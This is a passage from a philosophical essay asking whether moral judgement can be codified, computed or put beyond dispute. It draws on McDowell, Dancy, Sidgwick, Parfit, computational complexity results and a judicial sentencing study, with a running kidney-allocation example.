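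McDowell argued that this ability does not consist in knowing a general principle and deducing the right decision from it and the facts of the case, which is how a moral formula works. However "subtle and thoughtful" the author of a code is, he wrote, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes the author as wrong. The author need not have changed his mind, because no universal formula could have captured his view in the first place.

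Suppose the hospital decides that patients who turn down a kidney lose all their points for waiting, so that nobody holds out for a perfect match. Arthur then turns one down so that a dying boy can have it, and he goes to the back of the queue. The rule's author sees that this is wrong and adds an exception for patients who decline for someone else's sake. The next patient declines for the sake of a rich stranger who has paid him. The author rules out payment, and then a woman declines for the sake of her brother, who has paid her rent for years. The author may know how to judge each of these cases, but he did not learn that from the rules.

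McDowell thought it should be plain to "an unprejudiced eye" that the exceptions to moral rules never run out, but he did not prove it. Most of his argument is about the prejudice, which is the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that someone could state. On that assumption, judging case by case without such a principle looks arbitrary.

McDowell answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the teacher's rule, but it also fits the rule "add 2 as far as 1000 and 4 after that". Further explanation may not help, because he could interpret that in an unexpected way too.

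McDowell accepted that we are right to be confident that our pupils will write 1002. But he thought this confidence rests on people largely sharing a sense of what is similar to what, not on a mechanism in the mind that guarantees the next step. Even arithmetic depends on this shared sense. So when a committee member says "Don't you see that this case is different?", her colleagues cannot dismiss her merely because she has no formula.

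This argument defends uncodifiability against one objection, but it does not show that ethics has no formula. McDowell accepted that we can derive the next number in the series as compellingly as the conclusion of a proof, and that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind ethics has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Kant's categorical imperative had the same standing as a basic rule of logic, his followers would have no need to worry. McDowell's case therefore depends on the claim that exceptions will keep appearing.

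In *The Morality Machine*, Badger describes a classroom game in which he asks students to write a "constitution" of moral principles in order of priority and then apply it to difficult cases. The result was "mayhem", and the most common demand was to rewrite the constitution for each case. Badger eventually persuaded most of them to accept three principles: respect people's deepest commitments, minimise suffering, and promote autonomy.

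Badger then gave the students the case of a runaway railway carriage that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. His constitution requires diverting it. Some students wanted to add a rule against causing suffering and rank it above the rule about minimising suffering. Badger asked them to imagine that the one worker could position himself so that he lost only a foot. He suspected that many who would not kill the man would now divert the carriage. The new rule would then have to forbid only "significant" suffering, and someone would have to decide whether losing a foot, or a whole leg, is significant.

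Badger kept his original three principles and accepted what they implied about the carriage. This is a serious reply to McDowell, because when a rule's verdict seems wrong to its author, the author may be mistaken about the case. A utilitarian would say that he often is. To conclude from this that the rule is wrong, McDowell needs to trust the judgement of a virtuous person. Badger complains that this is circular: good people do the right things, and they know which things are right because they are good.

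McDowell accepted that nobody can demonstrate the rationality of virtue from outside. He thought this should make people humble, since selfish fantasy distorts what they see. But when two committee members disagree and both say "Don't you see?", humility does not settle their argument.

### Weighing duties

W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, allowed more room for rules than McDowell did, because he thought prima facie duties such as keeping promises always count. But he could not find a general rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

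Suppose a surgeon has promised Arthur the next suitable kidney, and Carla will die without it. The promise may have been a passing remark on a ward round or a written undertaking. Arthur may have given up his place at another hospital because of it. Carla's chances of surviving the operation may be good or poor. A formula that weighed promises against lives would have to take account of all this, and Ross did not think any formula could. He thought that our sense of what to do in the particular case is fallible but is the only guide we have, and he cited Aristotle's remark about perception.

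The Andersons' program did learn such a rule for three duties, but people used much of the judgement Ross had in mind when they chose the scores they gave it.

### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought that Ross had conceded too much to principles. Dancy's *particularism* is the view that moral thought does not depend on principles at all, not even on principles about what counts in favour of an act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

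His main argument is *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or "even a reason on the other side", as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him. For example, a nurse thinks of a funny remark. That it is funny is a reason to say it to a nervous patient who enjoys jokes, but a reason to keep quiet around a family who have just lost their father. If she is reading out a dosage, it may not matter either way.

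Dancy's followers have names for the parts of the context that affect whether something is a reason and how strong it is. The patient's liking for jokes is an *enabler*, because without it the remark's humour would be no reason to make it. If the remark is also cruel, the cruelty is a *defeater*, because it cancels the reason rather than outweighing it. A gloomy ward is an *intensifier*, because it strengthens the reason.

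Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, discusses two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if you discover that the lender stole it. The other example is less convincing. A father hurts his daughter by taking a pin out of her heel, and Dancy holds that the pain does not count against what he does. Yet a painless method would have been better, which suggests that the pain did count against the act and that the benefit outweighed it.

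Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples all concern reasons that depend on deeper ones. Borrowing matters because of what we owe to owners, and the thief was not the owner. Crisp thinks that some reasons at the deepest level never change. For example, causing suffering to an animal that cannot reason always counts against an act. Another way to resist holism is to include the context in the reason, so that the nurse's reason is that the remark would amuse a patient who would welcome it. Particularists answer that reasons will then become so detailed that the same one hardly ever occurs twice.

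Even if holism is true, it does not rule out a formula. "Make the funny remark if the listener will welcome it and it hurts nobody" is a rule, although it treats humour as a reason only in some contexts. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant arguably treated happiness the same way, as counting in favour of an act only if the act is otherwise consistent with the moral law. Dancy replied that if reasons can vary like this, any true principle would be a "cosmic accident". But whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle.

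Dancy, a particularist, says that reasons "count in favour" of acts, but also that no finite statement could describe how they combine into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argued that these claims are in tension, because it is hard to understand what "counting in favour" means without a general account of how adding a reason affects the verdict.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts *supervenience*, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A particularist who accepts it can't excuse a committee that picks Carla on Monday and Beth on Thursday from the same files. Supervenience also implies that an infinitely long table could list every possible case with its correct verdict. No hospital could write this table, and both sides agree that it would not be a moral principle, because it would include countless irrelevant details and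 explain nothing.

### Must there be a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought there must be something shorter than the infinite table. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, starts from how new facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We learn that she had to break it to save a life and decide she acted rightly. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion.

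People learn to make such judgements from a limited number of examples, and then apply words like "right" to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. Learners would have nothing to pick up, and using the word correctly would be no different from using it at random. They concluded that there must be a pattern, even if nobody has managed to state it.

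McDowell had already offered a different account of learning. A parent shows a child what to do in a few situations and talks about why. If the child has to guess a universal formula from so little, his success is even more mysterious. A simpler explanation is that people share enough of their nature and way of life for this sort of teaching to sharpen their sense of which situations are alike. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, also offers a limited defence of the particularists against Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

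McDowell's account explains how a child can learn without guessing a formula, but it doesn't settle whether an observer could find a pattern in what the child has learned. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and linguists may still discover the rule. McKeever and Ridge use this comparison to show that people can see the right answer directly even if there are moral principles.

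McKeever and Ridge go further in their argument from practical wisdom. A wise person judges well in a very wide range of new situations. According to *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), which disputes the argument, they think the best explanation is that she has absorbed a "finite and manageable" set of principles that have no exceptions or vague qualifications and together cover all of morality.

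Critics have questioned how wise anyone is. A person who judges well in most situations, but fails in completely new ones, may need only rules of thumb and experience. This seems true of real people, and McKeever and Ridge admit they are describing an ideal. Even if they are correct, the principles they describe are in the wise person's head, and she may be no better at writing them down than most speakers are at writing a grammar of their own language.

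A computer could perhaps use a pattern that nobody can write down. Engineers can give a statistical model thousands of cases and people's verdicts on them, then adjust its internal numbers until its answers match. The model can then judge new cases, although nobody can derive a principle from those numbers. If it agreed with wise people on cases unlike those in its training, moral judgement would be computable. Strictly speaking, it would also be codifiable, since the model is a finite set of instructions.

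But it would not be the kind of science that Descartes, Locke and Leibniz hoped for. Arthur can check every line of the hospital's points system and say which one he disputes. He could see that the model ranks Carla first and inspect the few billion multiplications behind the ranking, but none of them is a reason he could accept or reject. His only reason to trust the ranking would be the model's record in other cases, and people would have to judge which of its answers in those cases were right.

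The problem raised by Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000, also arises for models trained on examples. Any finite set of training cases fits many patterns, which differ on later cases. Few children continue the series as this pupil does, because they are human like their teachers and share their sense of what is similar. We have to test a model to find out whether it has learned the same sense from its examples, and no finite number of tests can cover every case.

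### The cost of finding the best action

Even if McDowell and Dancy are wrong and someone discovers a correct and complete moral formula, a computer might take too long to apply it. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar example to explain this problem.

You could choose a salad by scoring each ingredient from −10 to +10 for taste and taking everything that scores above 5. This takes one decision per ingredient, but it can combine sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which both score highly alone and are disgusting together. To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider every combination. Each ingredient can be in or out, so 30 ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, possible salads, excluding the empty bowl. Imagining one every second would take about 34 years.

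Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose the hospital has a list of 30 measures that might reduce deaths among patients waiting for kidneys, such as a night clinic, free taxis, a second surgeon and a second operating theatre. The night clinic achieves little without the taxis, because the last bus leaves at six, and the second surgeon can't do much without the second theatre. If the hospital scores each measure separately, it will miss these connections. If it scores every combination, it will have as many to score as the salad maker.

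A faster computer helps less than one might expect. The last column shows how long it would take to check every combination at a billion per second:

| Measures | Checks, one at a time | Checks, every combination | Time for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | A millionth of a second |
| 30 | 30 | About 1.1 billion | One second |
| 50 | 50 | About 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
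| 60 | 60 | About 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |

(Stenseke gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which seems to be a slip.) Each extra measure doubles the work. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time a computer needs to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in its size, n, such as n² or n³. For 60 measures, n² is only 3,600. The number of combinations, 2ⁿ, eventually outgrows every polynomial.

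If a combination can have any value, there is no shortcut to finding the best one, because any combination left unchecked might be the best. Real problems are often easier. If the taxis affect only the clinic and the theatre affects only the surgeon, a program can deal with each pair separately. Results about tractability usually describe the worst case, so they don't show that every actual decision is too hard to compute, and choosing between Arthur, Beth and Carla takes only three sums.

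Stenseke examined theories based on consequences, duties and virtue, and found that most of the problems they pose are intractable, especially if the answer has to be the best possible one. The difficulties come from the number of possible plans, uncertainty about causes, the strategic choices of other agents, and logic and learning themselves. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

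Stenseke describes a trade-off between the best answer and an efficient one, and suggests looking for compromises that are good enough for the time available. The hospital could start with the most useful measure and keep adding whichever one helps most, which would need at most a few hundred comparisons. This method might overlook the surgeon and the theatre, since neither is much use without the other.

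Utilitarians have long allowed for this by separating what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Similarly, an investor succeeds by buying low and selling high, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice.

The shortcut weakens any claim that the answer is incontrovertible. Two hospitals that accept the same formula and the same facts may use different shortcuts and adopt different plans. Anyone can calculate which of the two plans scores higher, but often nobody can show that it is the best of the billion billion, so a critic can reasonably suspect that there is a better one.

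These limits do not favour a human committee over a program. They hold for any ordinary kind of computer, and if brains work within similar limits, the committee will not find the best of 2⁶⁰ combinations either. Stenseke thinks his analysis could also help show how much a moral theory can reasonably require of people.

### The halting problem

A stronger claim is that a moral machine might never reach an answer. It relies on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

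In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the theorem to machines that infer their moral principles from examples. He takes moral questions to have the form "Does this action have this moral property?" and requires the answer to be consistent with all of the machine's earlier moral commitments. Nobody can guarantee in advance that a machine examining its own commitments will ever finish. In his main example, a military drone might fail to decide between two actions. He concludes that such machines cannot be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every case.

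The theorem is too weak to support this conclusion. It rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will. The hospital's points system, for example, adds a few numbers for each patient and finishes. Engineers can also give any program a time limit, after which it defaults to the safest option or calls a person. The drone might still do the wrong thing, but it would not get stuck. Descartes similarly advised lost travellers to pick a direction and keep walking.

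The argument is partly right, though. If a machine's commitments can be written in a sufficiently rich logical language, no program can determine in every case whether they are consistent. No formula, therefore, could answer every question in such a language. This limit affects the most ambitious versions of Leibniz's calculation more than a drone or a hospital, which can use a simpler language.

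Passamonti's standard may also exclude people. He takes his account of moral reasoning from the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, who describe how people check a judgement against their other commitments, and he assumes that machines would reason in the same way. If that process may never end in a machine, it may never end in a person who follows it faithfully. People usually stop because they get tired or run out of time, as when a kidney must be transplanted soon, and they still count as moral agents. To exclude only machines, Passamonti would have to show that human moral reasoning is not a computation, which Turing's theorem does not establish.

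## Whether the first principles of morality can be put beyond dispute

Even if someone wrote down a complete set of moral rules that a computer could apply in a reasonable time, people could still ask why they should accept the first principles behind those rules. Any doubt about the axioms of a proof carries over to its conclusion, and several small doubts add up. A committee that is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

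Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument can also reject one of its premises. Suppose the hospital argues that a kidney ought to go to whoever would gain the most years of life, that Carla would gain the most, and that she therefore ought to get it. Arthur can agree that the argument is valid but reply that his six years of waiting obviously ought to count, so the premise about years of life must be false. He would be inconsistent only if he accepted both premises and still rejected the conclusion. To put its verdict beyond dispute, the hospital would need a moral premise that nobody could rationally give up in this way.

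### From "is" to "ought"

Moral axioms would be easier to agree on if they followed from facts, since people can often settle disputes about facts. In the part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* on morals, the Scottish philosopher David Hume warned that in a long chain of reasoning we must "preserve to the end the evidence of the first propositions". A little later he objected that in every system of morality he had found, the writer reasoned for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly used "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume thought the writer should explain how an "ought" could follow from statements that did not contain one.

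The hospital estimates that Carla would live ten years longer with the kidney than Arthur would. It does not follow that she ought to get it unless someone adds a premise such as "kidneys ought to go to whoever would live longest", which Arthur rejects.

In 1960 the logician A. N. Prior gave arguments that seem to break Hume's rule. One infers from "tea-drinking is common in England" that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because an "either ... or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, replies that it would be just as valid if the second half were "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". He calls the "ought" in Prior's conclusion vacuous because any other expression of the same grammatical type could replace it without making the argument invalid. He defends the rule that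 a non-vacuous "ought" cannot appear in the conclusion of a valid argument unless "ought" appears in the premises.

In a better-known attempt, John Searle starts from the fact that a man said "I promise" and concludes that the man ought to do what he promised. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, describes this kind of conclusion as evaluative, though perhaps not moral. The man ought to keep his promise under the rules of promising, much as a chess player in check ought to get out of it under the rules of chess, but he can still ask whether he ought to follow the rules.

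Philosophers disagree about how much Hume's rule reveals about morality. For Pigden, it is a fact about logic. Nobody can derive substantial conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but nobody infers from this that hedgehogs lie outside the natural world. Gerhard Schurz thinks the rule depends on special features of "ought" and so does set moral claims apart. Russell's *How to prove Hume's Law* (2022) derives a precise version of the rule from a theorem that also covers less controversial limits on what premises can entail. One such limit, which she discusses in *Barriers to entailment* (2023), is that premises about the past never entail a conclusion about the future.

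This comparison is useful because people still have excellent evidence about the future. Hume's rule concerns deduction, so facts might still support a moral conclusion in some looser way, but that support would not make the conclusion as certain as a theorem. The rule doesn't show that moral claims are false or a matter of taste, and it doesn't exclude a definition that connects facts with values. Pigden points out that Hume himself defined virtue as any mental quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval.

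### Moore's question and Harris's answer

If "good" meant "pleasant", psychologists could find out what is good. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore tested such definitions in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), with what philosophers now call the open question argument. Someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Similarly, if "good" meant "what we desire to desire", it would make no sense to ask whether desiring to desire something is good, but people understand that question. Moore concluded that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Sidgwick had already used a form of this argument in passing, against Bentham among others.

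Critics reply that a definition can be correct without being obvious. The theorem Locke cites about the external angle of a triangle follows from what a triangle is, yet people can doubt it. So Moore's question doesn't refute every definition of "good". But a geometer can remove the doubt with a proof, and nobody has found a comparable proof that "good" means "pleasant".

The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris thinks one definition survives Moore's question. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he argues that moral questions are about the well-being of conscious creatures, which depends on facts about brains and the world, so science can in principle determine human values. He asks readers to imagine a universe in which everyone suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. He reasons that if anything is bad, this is, and that there must be better and worse ways of moving away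 from it.

Critics usually object that Harris assumes well-being is what matters and uses science only to measure it. He answers that every science starts from something it can't prove. Medicine assumes that health is worth having, and doctors don't stop treating people because someone might deny it.

This answer is fair, but it concedes that well-being is an axiom. It is also easier to agree that universal misery is bad than that only well-being counts. Arthur may accept that Carla would gain more well-being from the kidney and still think that his wait gives him a stronger claim. Brain scans might one day show how much each patient would gain, but not whether the hospital may break a promise to Arthur to produce the larger gain.

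In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a later chapter of the same book, Moore accepted that all claims about what is good rest on an unproved proposition that people must simply accept or reject. He called such propositions self-evident, but warned that seeming true to him, or even to all mankind, does not make a proposition true. It is only his reason for believing it. Moore rejected "pleasure is the only good" on this basis, but a hedonist to whom it seems evident has an equal right to accept it.

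### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874, offered a way to check such appearances. A principle that seems self-evident reaches the highest certainty available only if it passes four tests:

- *Clarity*: its terms are clear and precise.
- *Reflection*: it still seems self-evident after careful thought.
- *Consistency*: it does not conflict with anything else that one accepts as self-evident.
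- *Agreement*: nobody denies it whose judgement one has as much reason to trust as one's own.

The test of reflection, which comes from Descartes, is to ask whether one clearly and distinctly apprehends the principle to be true. Unlike Descartes, Sidgwick did not think this gave complete protection against error, but he thought it was especially necessary in ethics, because people can mistake strong feelings and old habits for insight. He observed that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, and realise only on reflection that custom is the final authority on politeness.

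Most everyday moral rules failed the tests. Almost everyone accepts them while they are vague, but many people stop accepting them when someone makes them precise. Everyone at the hospital agrees that it should treat patients fairly, but they disagree as soon as somebody proposes one point for each year of waiting. Sidgwick did not find even "I ought to keep my promises" self-evident, even if it was true.

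Sidgwick thought that three principles contained something self-evident:

- *Justice*: if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different people.
- *Prudence*: the mere fact that one moment of a person's life comes earlier than another is no reason for him to care more about it.
- *Benevolence*: one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", so each of us ought to care about other people's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or less certain.

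Henry Sidgwick thought the principle that he ought not to prefer his own lesser good to someone else's greater good was as evident as the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. This principle and his axiom of justice, which requires treating similar cases alike, are strong candidates for moral axioms. A committee member who wants a kidney to go to her friend, but would protest if a colleague did the same for his, violates the axiom of justice, and it is hard to see how she could defend herself.

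But Sidgwick admitted that such principles are too abstract to determine what anyone should do in a particular case. Justice requires the hospital to apply its rules impartially but leaves open which rules it should have. Benevolence gives equal weight to Arthur's good and Carla's without specifying what their good consists of. Sidgwick believed it was pleasure, but he treated that as a separate claim.

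He may also have dismissed promises too quickly, since he tested the rule in a form that allowed no exceptions. Ross thought his weaker principle, that a promise always counts for something, was as self-evident as an axiom of mathematics. Because that principle claims less, it avoids more counterexamples but also settles fewer cases.

### The egoist's way out

Sidgwick's axioms can conflict too. Suppose a hospital porter could save Arthur by donating a kidney, at some risk and with no benefit to himself. Benevolence requires him to do it if Arthur would gain more than the porter would lose. But the porter may reply that it is irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to anyone else's.

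A utilitarian could try to prove to the porter that he ought to aim at everyone's happiness. But Sidgwick saw that the proof works only if the porter claims that his own happiness is part of a universal good. The porter can avoid the conclusion by claiming only that his happiness is the rational aim for him. Sidgwick did not see how to prove him wrong, because the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental.

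Duty and self-interest would never conflict if God, or the order of the world, always rewarded duty. Sidgwick wanted this to be true but had no clear intuition that it was, so he had to admit "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in what seems reasonable. He concluded that people would have to give up on making morality completely rational. They would still have reason to do their duty when it agreed with their interests, but in the rarer cases of conflict their choice would have to depend on non-rational impulses. The first edition had ended more bleakly. *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, a paper on its last chapter, quotes Sidgwick's remark that the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a chaos.

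By his test of consistency, at least one of the conflicting principles contained an error, and he could not say which.

### When plausible axioms collide

Someone might escape Sidgwick's contradiction by rejecting egoism, as many moralists do. But impartial principles can conflict with one another as well, especially when the number of people varies. Suppose a number can represent each person's welfare, and anything above 0 means a life worth living. Compare three imaginary populations:

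| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 10, and another 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Three principles look hard to deny:

- *Addition*: an outcome is at least as good as another if it differs only by including extra people with lives worth living.
- *Levelling*: between two outcomes with the same number of people, one is better if it has more total welfare and shares it equally.
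- *Transitivity*: if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z.

A+ is at least as good as A by addition, and B is better than A+ by levelling. It follows by transitivity that B is better than A, though everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A.

Many people could accept that, but the same steps can be repeated. Adding 200 people at 3.2 to B and then levelling everyone at 6.4 gives a still better result. Each round doubles the population and cuts the welfare level by a fifth, leaving 102,400 people at about 1.07 after ten rounds and nearly 105 million at about 0.12 after twenty. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any population of people with excellent lives, there would be a better one that is much larger and in which lives are barely worth living.

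Each way out has a drawback. A judge who goes by average welfare can reject addition, because the average falls from 10 to 7 between A and A+. But adding one person in torment, at −5, to A lowers the average only to about 9.85, so the judge must prefer adding that person to adding a hundred people at 4. Dropping transitivity allows circular rankings, like the committee's preferences among Arthur, Beth and Carla. Parfit later suggested that outcomes such as A and A+ may be only roughly comparable, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal.

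Other philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, as anyone who simply adds up welfare must. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists published an article arguing that a theory can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems to the effect that the trouble does not come from one unlucky choice of principles. In a version from 2011, he showed that no transitive ranking of possible populations can satisfy all five of these conditions, which are simplified here:

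- *Egalitarian dominance*: of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is equally well off, and better off than anyone in the other.
- *General non-extreme priority*: raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones is at least as good as a slight gain for one person.
- *Non-elitism*: a slight loss for one of the best-off people is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
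- *Weak non-sadism*: for some number of miserable lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
- *Weak quality addition*: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number that are barely worth living.

The last condition permits the repugnant conclusion, so people who accept that conclusion still have to reject at least one of the conditions. The proof is about as close to indisputable as anything in ethics, but it shows only that the conditions conflict and gives no reason to reject one rather than another.

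A hospital with three patients never has to compare populations of different sizes, so it could keep all these principles by applying them only when the number of people is fixed, where they are compatible. A government can't limit them in this way if its policies affect how many people will ever live.

### Reflective equilibrium

People who respond to Parfit's paradox weigh a principle against its result and revise whichever they trust less, instead of deducing conclusions from axioms. The American philosopher John Rawls described this method, called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). No belief serves as a foundation, and broader versions of the method also take scientific and philosophical theories into account.

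Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, reports that Rawls thought Sidgwick had used this method, while Peter Singer reads him as relying on self-evident propositions. Sidgwick's last page partly supports Rawls's reading. There he considers whether even natural science rests on propositions that people accept only because they are strongly disposed to and because their other beliefs would not hold together without them. If so, he thought, it would be hard to reject a moral assumption with the same kind of support.

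The main objection is that different people may reach different equilibria. Suppose one member of the hospital's committee is surest of the principle of addition, and so accepts the repugnant conclusion. Another is surest that the conclusion is false, and so gives up the principle. Both now have consistent views, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Someone who starts with prejudiced judgements might also end up with views that are more consistent but no less prejudiced.

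Defenders of the method answer that people in equilibrium must take account of every relevant fact and argument. This should eliminate prejudices that depend on false beliefs about other groups, but it may not eliminate the disagreement over addition, which doesn't seem to depend on any fact. Rawls left open whether everyone would end up with the same principles. A person can therefore be justified in holding a principle that someone else can reasonably reject.

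### What philosophers accept

Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people on these adjustments. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of the latest PhilPapers survey, run in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. One question offered three families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person is like.

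| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Choose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The respondents agreed more about cases. Of them, 63.4% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 56.0% would not push a man off a footbridge to save five, while 22.0% would. Since 62.1% supported moral realism, most of them think there is a truth about morality, though no single theory of what that truth is has a majority.

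A moral axiom could still be certain despite this. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers took part, and those who did also disagreed about logic, with 53.6% favouring classical logic and 26.4% a non-classical one. If any disagreement ruled out certainty, people could be certain of very little.

Sidgwick's test of agreement is more discriminating, because it depends on who disagrees and whether one has more reason to suspect that person of error than oneself. A consequentialist has no obvious reason to think an equally careful deontologist is more likely to be mistaken.

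### Psychology as a referee

A consequentialist would have such a reason if scientists could show that deontologists reason badly. In *Archimedes in the lab*, Rini and Bruni doubt that they can. Archimedes supposedly boasted that he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand outside it. A scientific test could settle moral disputes from outside in a similar way only if it made no moral assumptions and clearly separated good moral reasoning from bad. Rini and Bruni find that the proposals so far fail to meet one condition or the other.

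The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, for example, thought that moral reasoning matures towards universal principles of justice. Carol Gilligan objected that many girls and young women reason instead from their relationships with particular people. Kohlberg had to classify this as immature, but that assumes abstract principles are the goal, which is what Gilligan disputed.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does not depend on any assumption about what matters morally. He points to framing effects, in which people judge the same case differently when the wording changes. In an experiment about an epidemic, people preferred a safe programme when the results were described as lives saved, and a risky one when they were described as deaths. He concludes that nobody should trust moral intuitions without further support in the many circumstances where framing affects them.

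Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, disputes the evidence. The description of the safe programme mentioned the 200 people who would be saved but not the 400 who would not, and he thinks people reasonably took this as a hint. The effect disappeared in a later study that described the options fully. According to Rini and Bruni, Sinnott-Armstrong has moved the dispute from ethics to the theory of rationality, where it is no closer to a solution.

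Rini and Bruni suspect that the two disputes have a common source. A woman might buy herself a present every day for a week. She could get more for her money by following the sales, but she saves her favourite for last because she wants the week to keep improving. Rini and Bruni guess that consequentialists will be more likely than others to call her irrational. If they are right, even Sidgwick's axiom of prudence is less secure than it looks, because he understood a person's good as a whole made up of the goods at different times, while the woman also cares about their order. Rini and Bruni present this as speculation and do not claim to have shown that a neutral test is impossible.

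### How much agreement is enough

The hospital cannot wait for these disputes to end before it allocates a kidney. Sidgwick held that premises must pass his four tests completely to have the highest certainty, but he thought premises that came close were enough to support conclusions people can trust.

How close they need to come depends on the decision. Suppose the committee members agree on every part of the points system except how much a year of waiting is worth. If it is worth *w* points, the totals are:

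- Arthur: 6*w* + 2
- Beth: 4*w* + 5
- Carla: 2*w* + 8

At 1.5 points a year, all three patients have 11 points. Carla ranks first at any lower rate and Arthur at any higher one. One member might defend half a point on utilitarian grounds, and another might defend 1.4 because she thinks patients earn a place in the queue. They can agree to give Carla the kidney without settling their disagreement about moral theory or the number.

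This kind of agreement is enough to act on if it includes people with different theories and the verdict does not change when the disputed numbers move a little. At 1.4 the agreement only just meets that standard, and since nobody can take back a transplanted kidney, the committee would have reason to ask more people before deciding. Arthur, who was not on the committee, might say that a year of waiting is worth 3 points. He could say so without being confused about anything, and the members would owe him an explanation of why they chose a lower figure and how he could challenge it.

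## Whether formulas make moral decisions more consistent

If the hospital's committee met again next month with the same three files, some members might no longer think that a year of waiting is worth 1.4 points. The points system would rank the patients in the same order every time, though a language model might not. Consistency is the most modest benefit that people claim for moral formulas, and the easiest to test. Its value depends on how inconsistent people are without a formula, and on whether their changes of mind are mistakes.

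### Fifty judges and the same files

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, describe an experiment that federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont carried out on themselves. Over six weeks, fifty judges read up to thirty reports of the kind that probation officers write before sentencing, and said what sentence they would give. The first twenty reports came from real cases of familiar types, with the names and dates changed. The prison terms in four of them ranged as follows:

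| Case | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax offence | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months | None, if he left the country |

In the extortion case, at least twelve judges gave fifteen years or more, and at least twelve others gave eight years or less, so a few eccentric judges did not cause the variation in sentences. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

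The judges knew nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have taken less care than in court. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, if at all, because experienced judges differed about as widely over the offences they saw most often. Parole would have reduced the differences in time served. In the extortion case, the earliest possible release was after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

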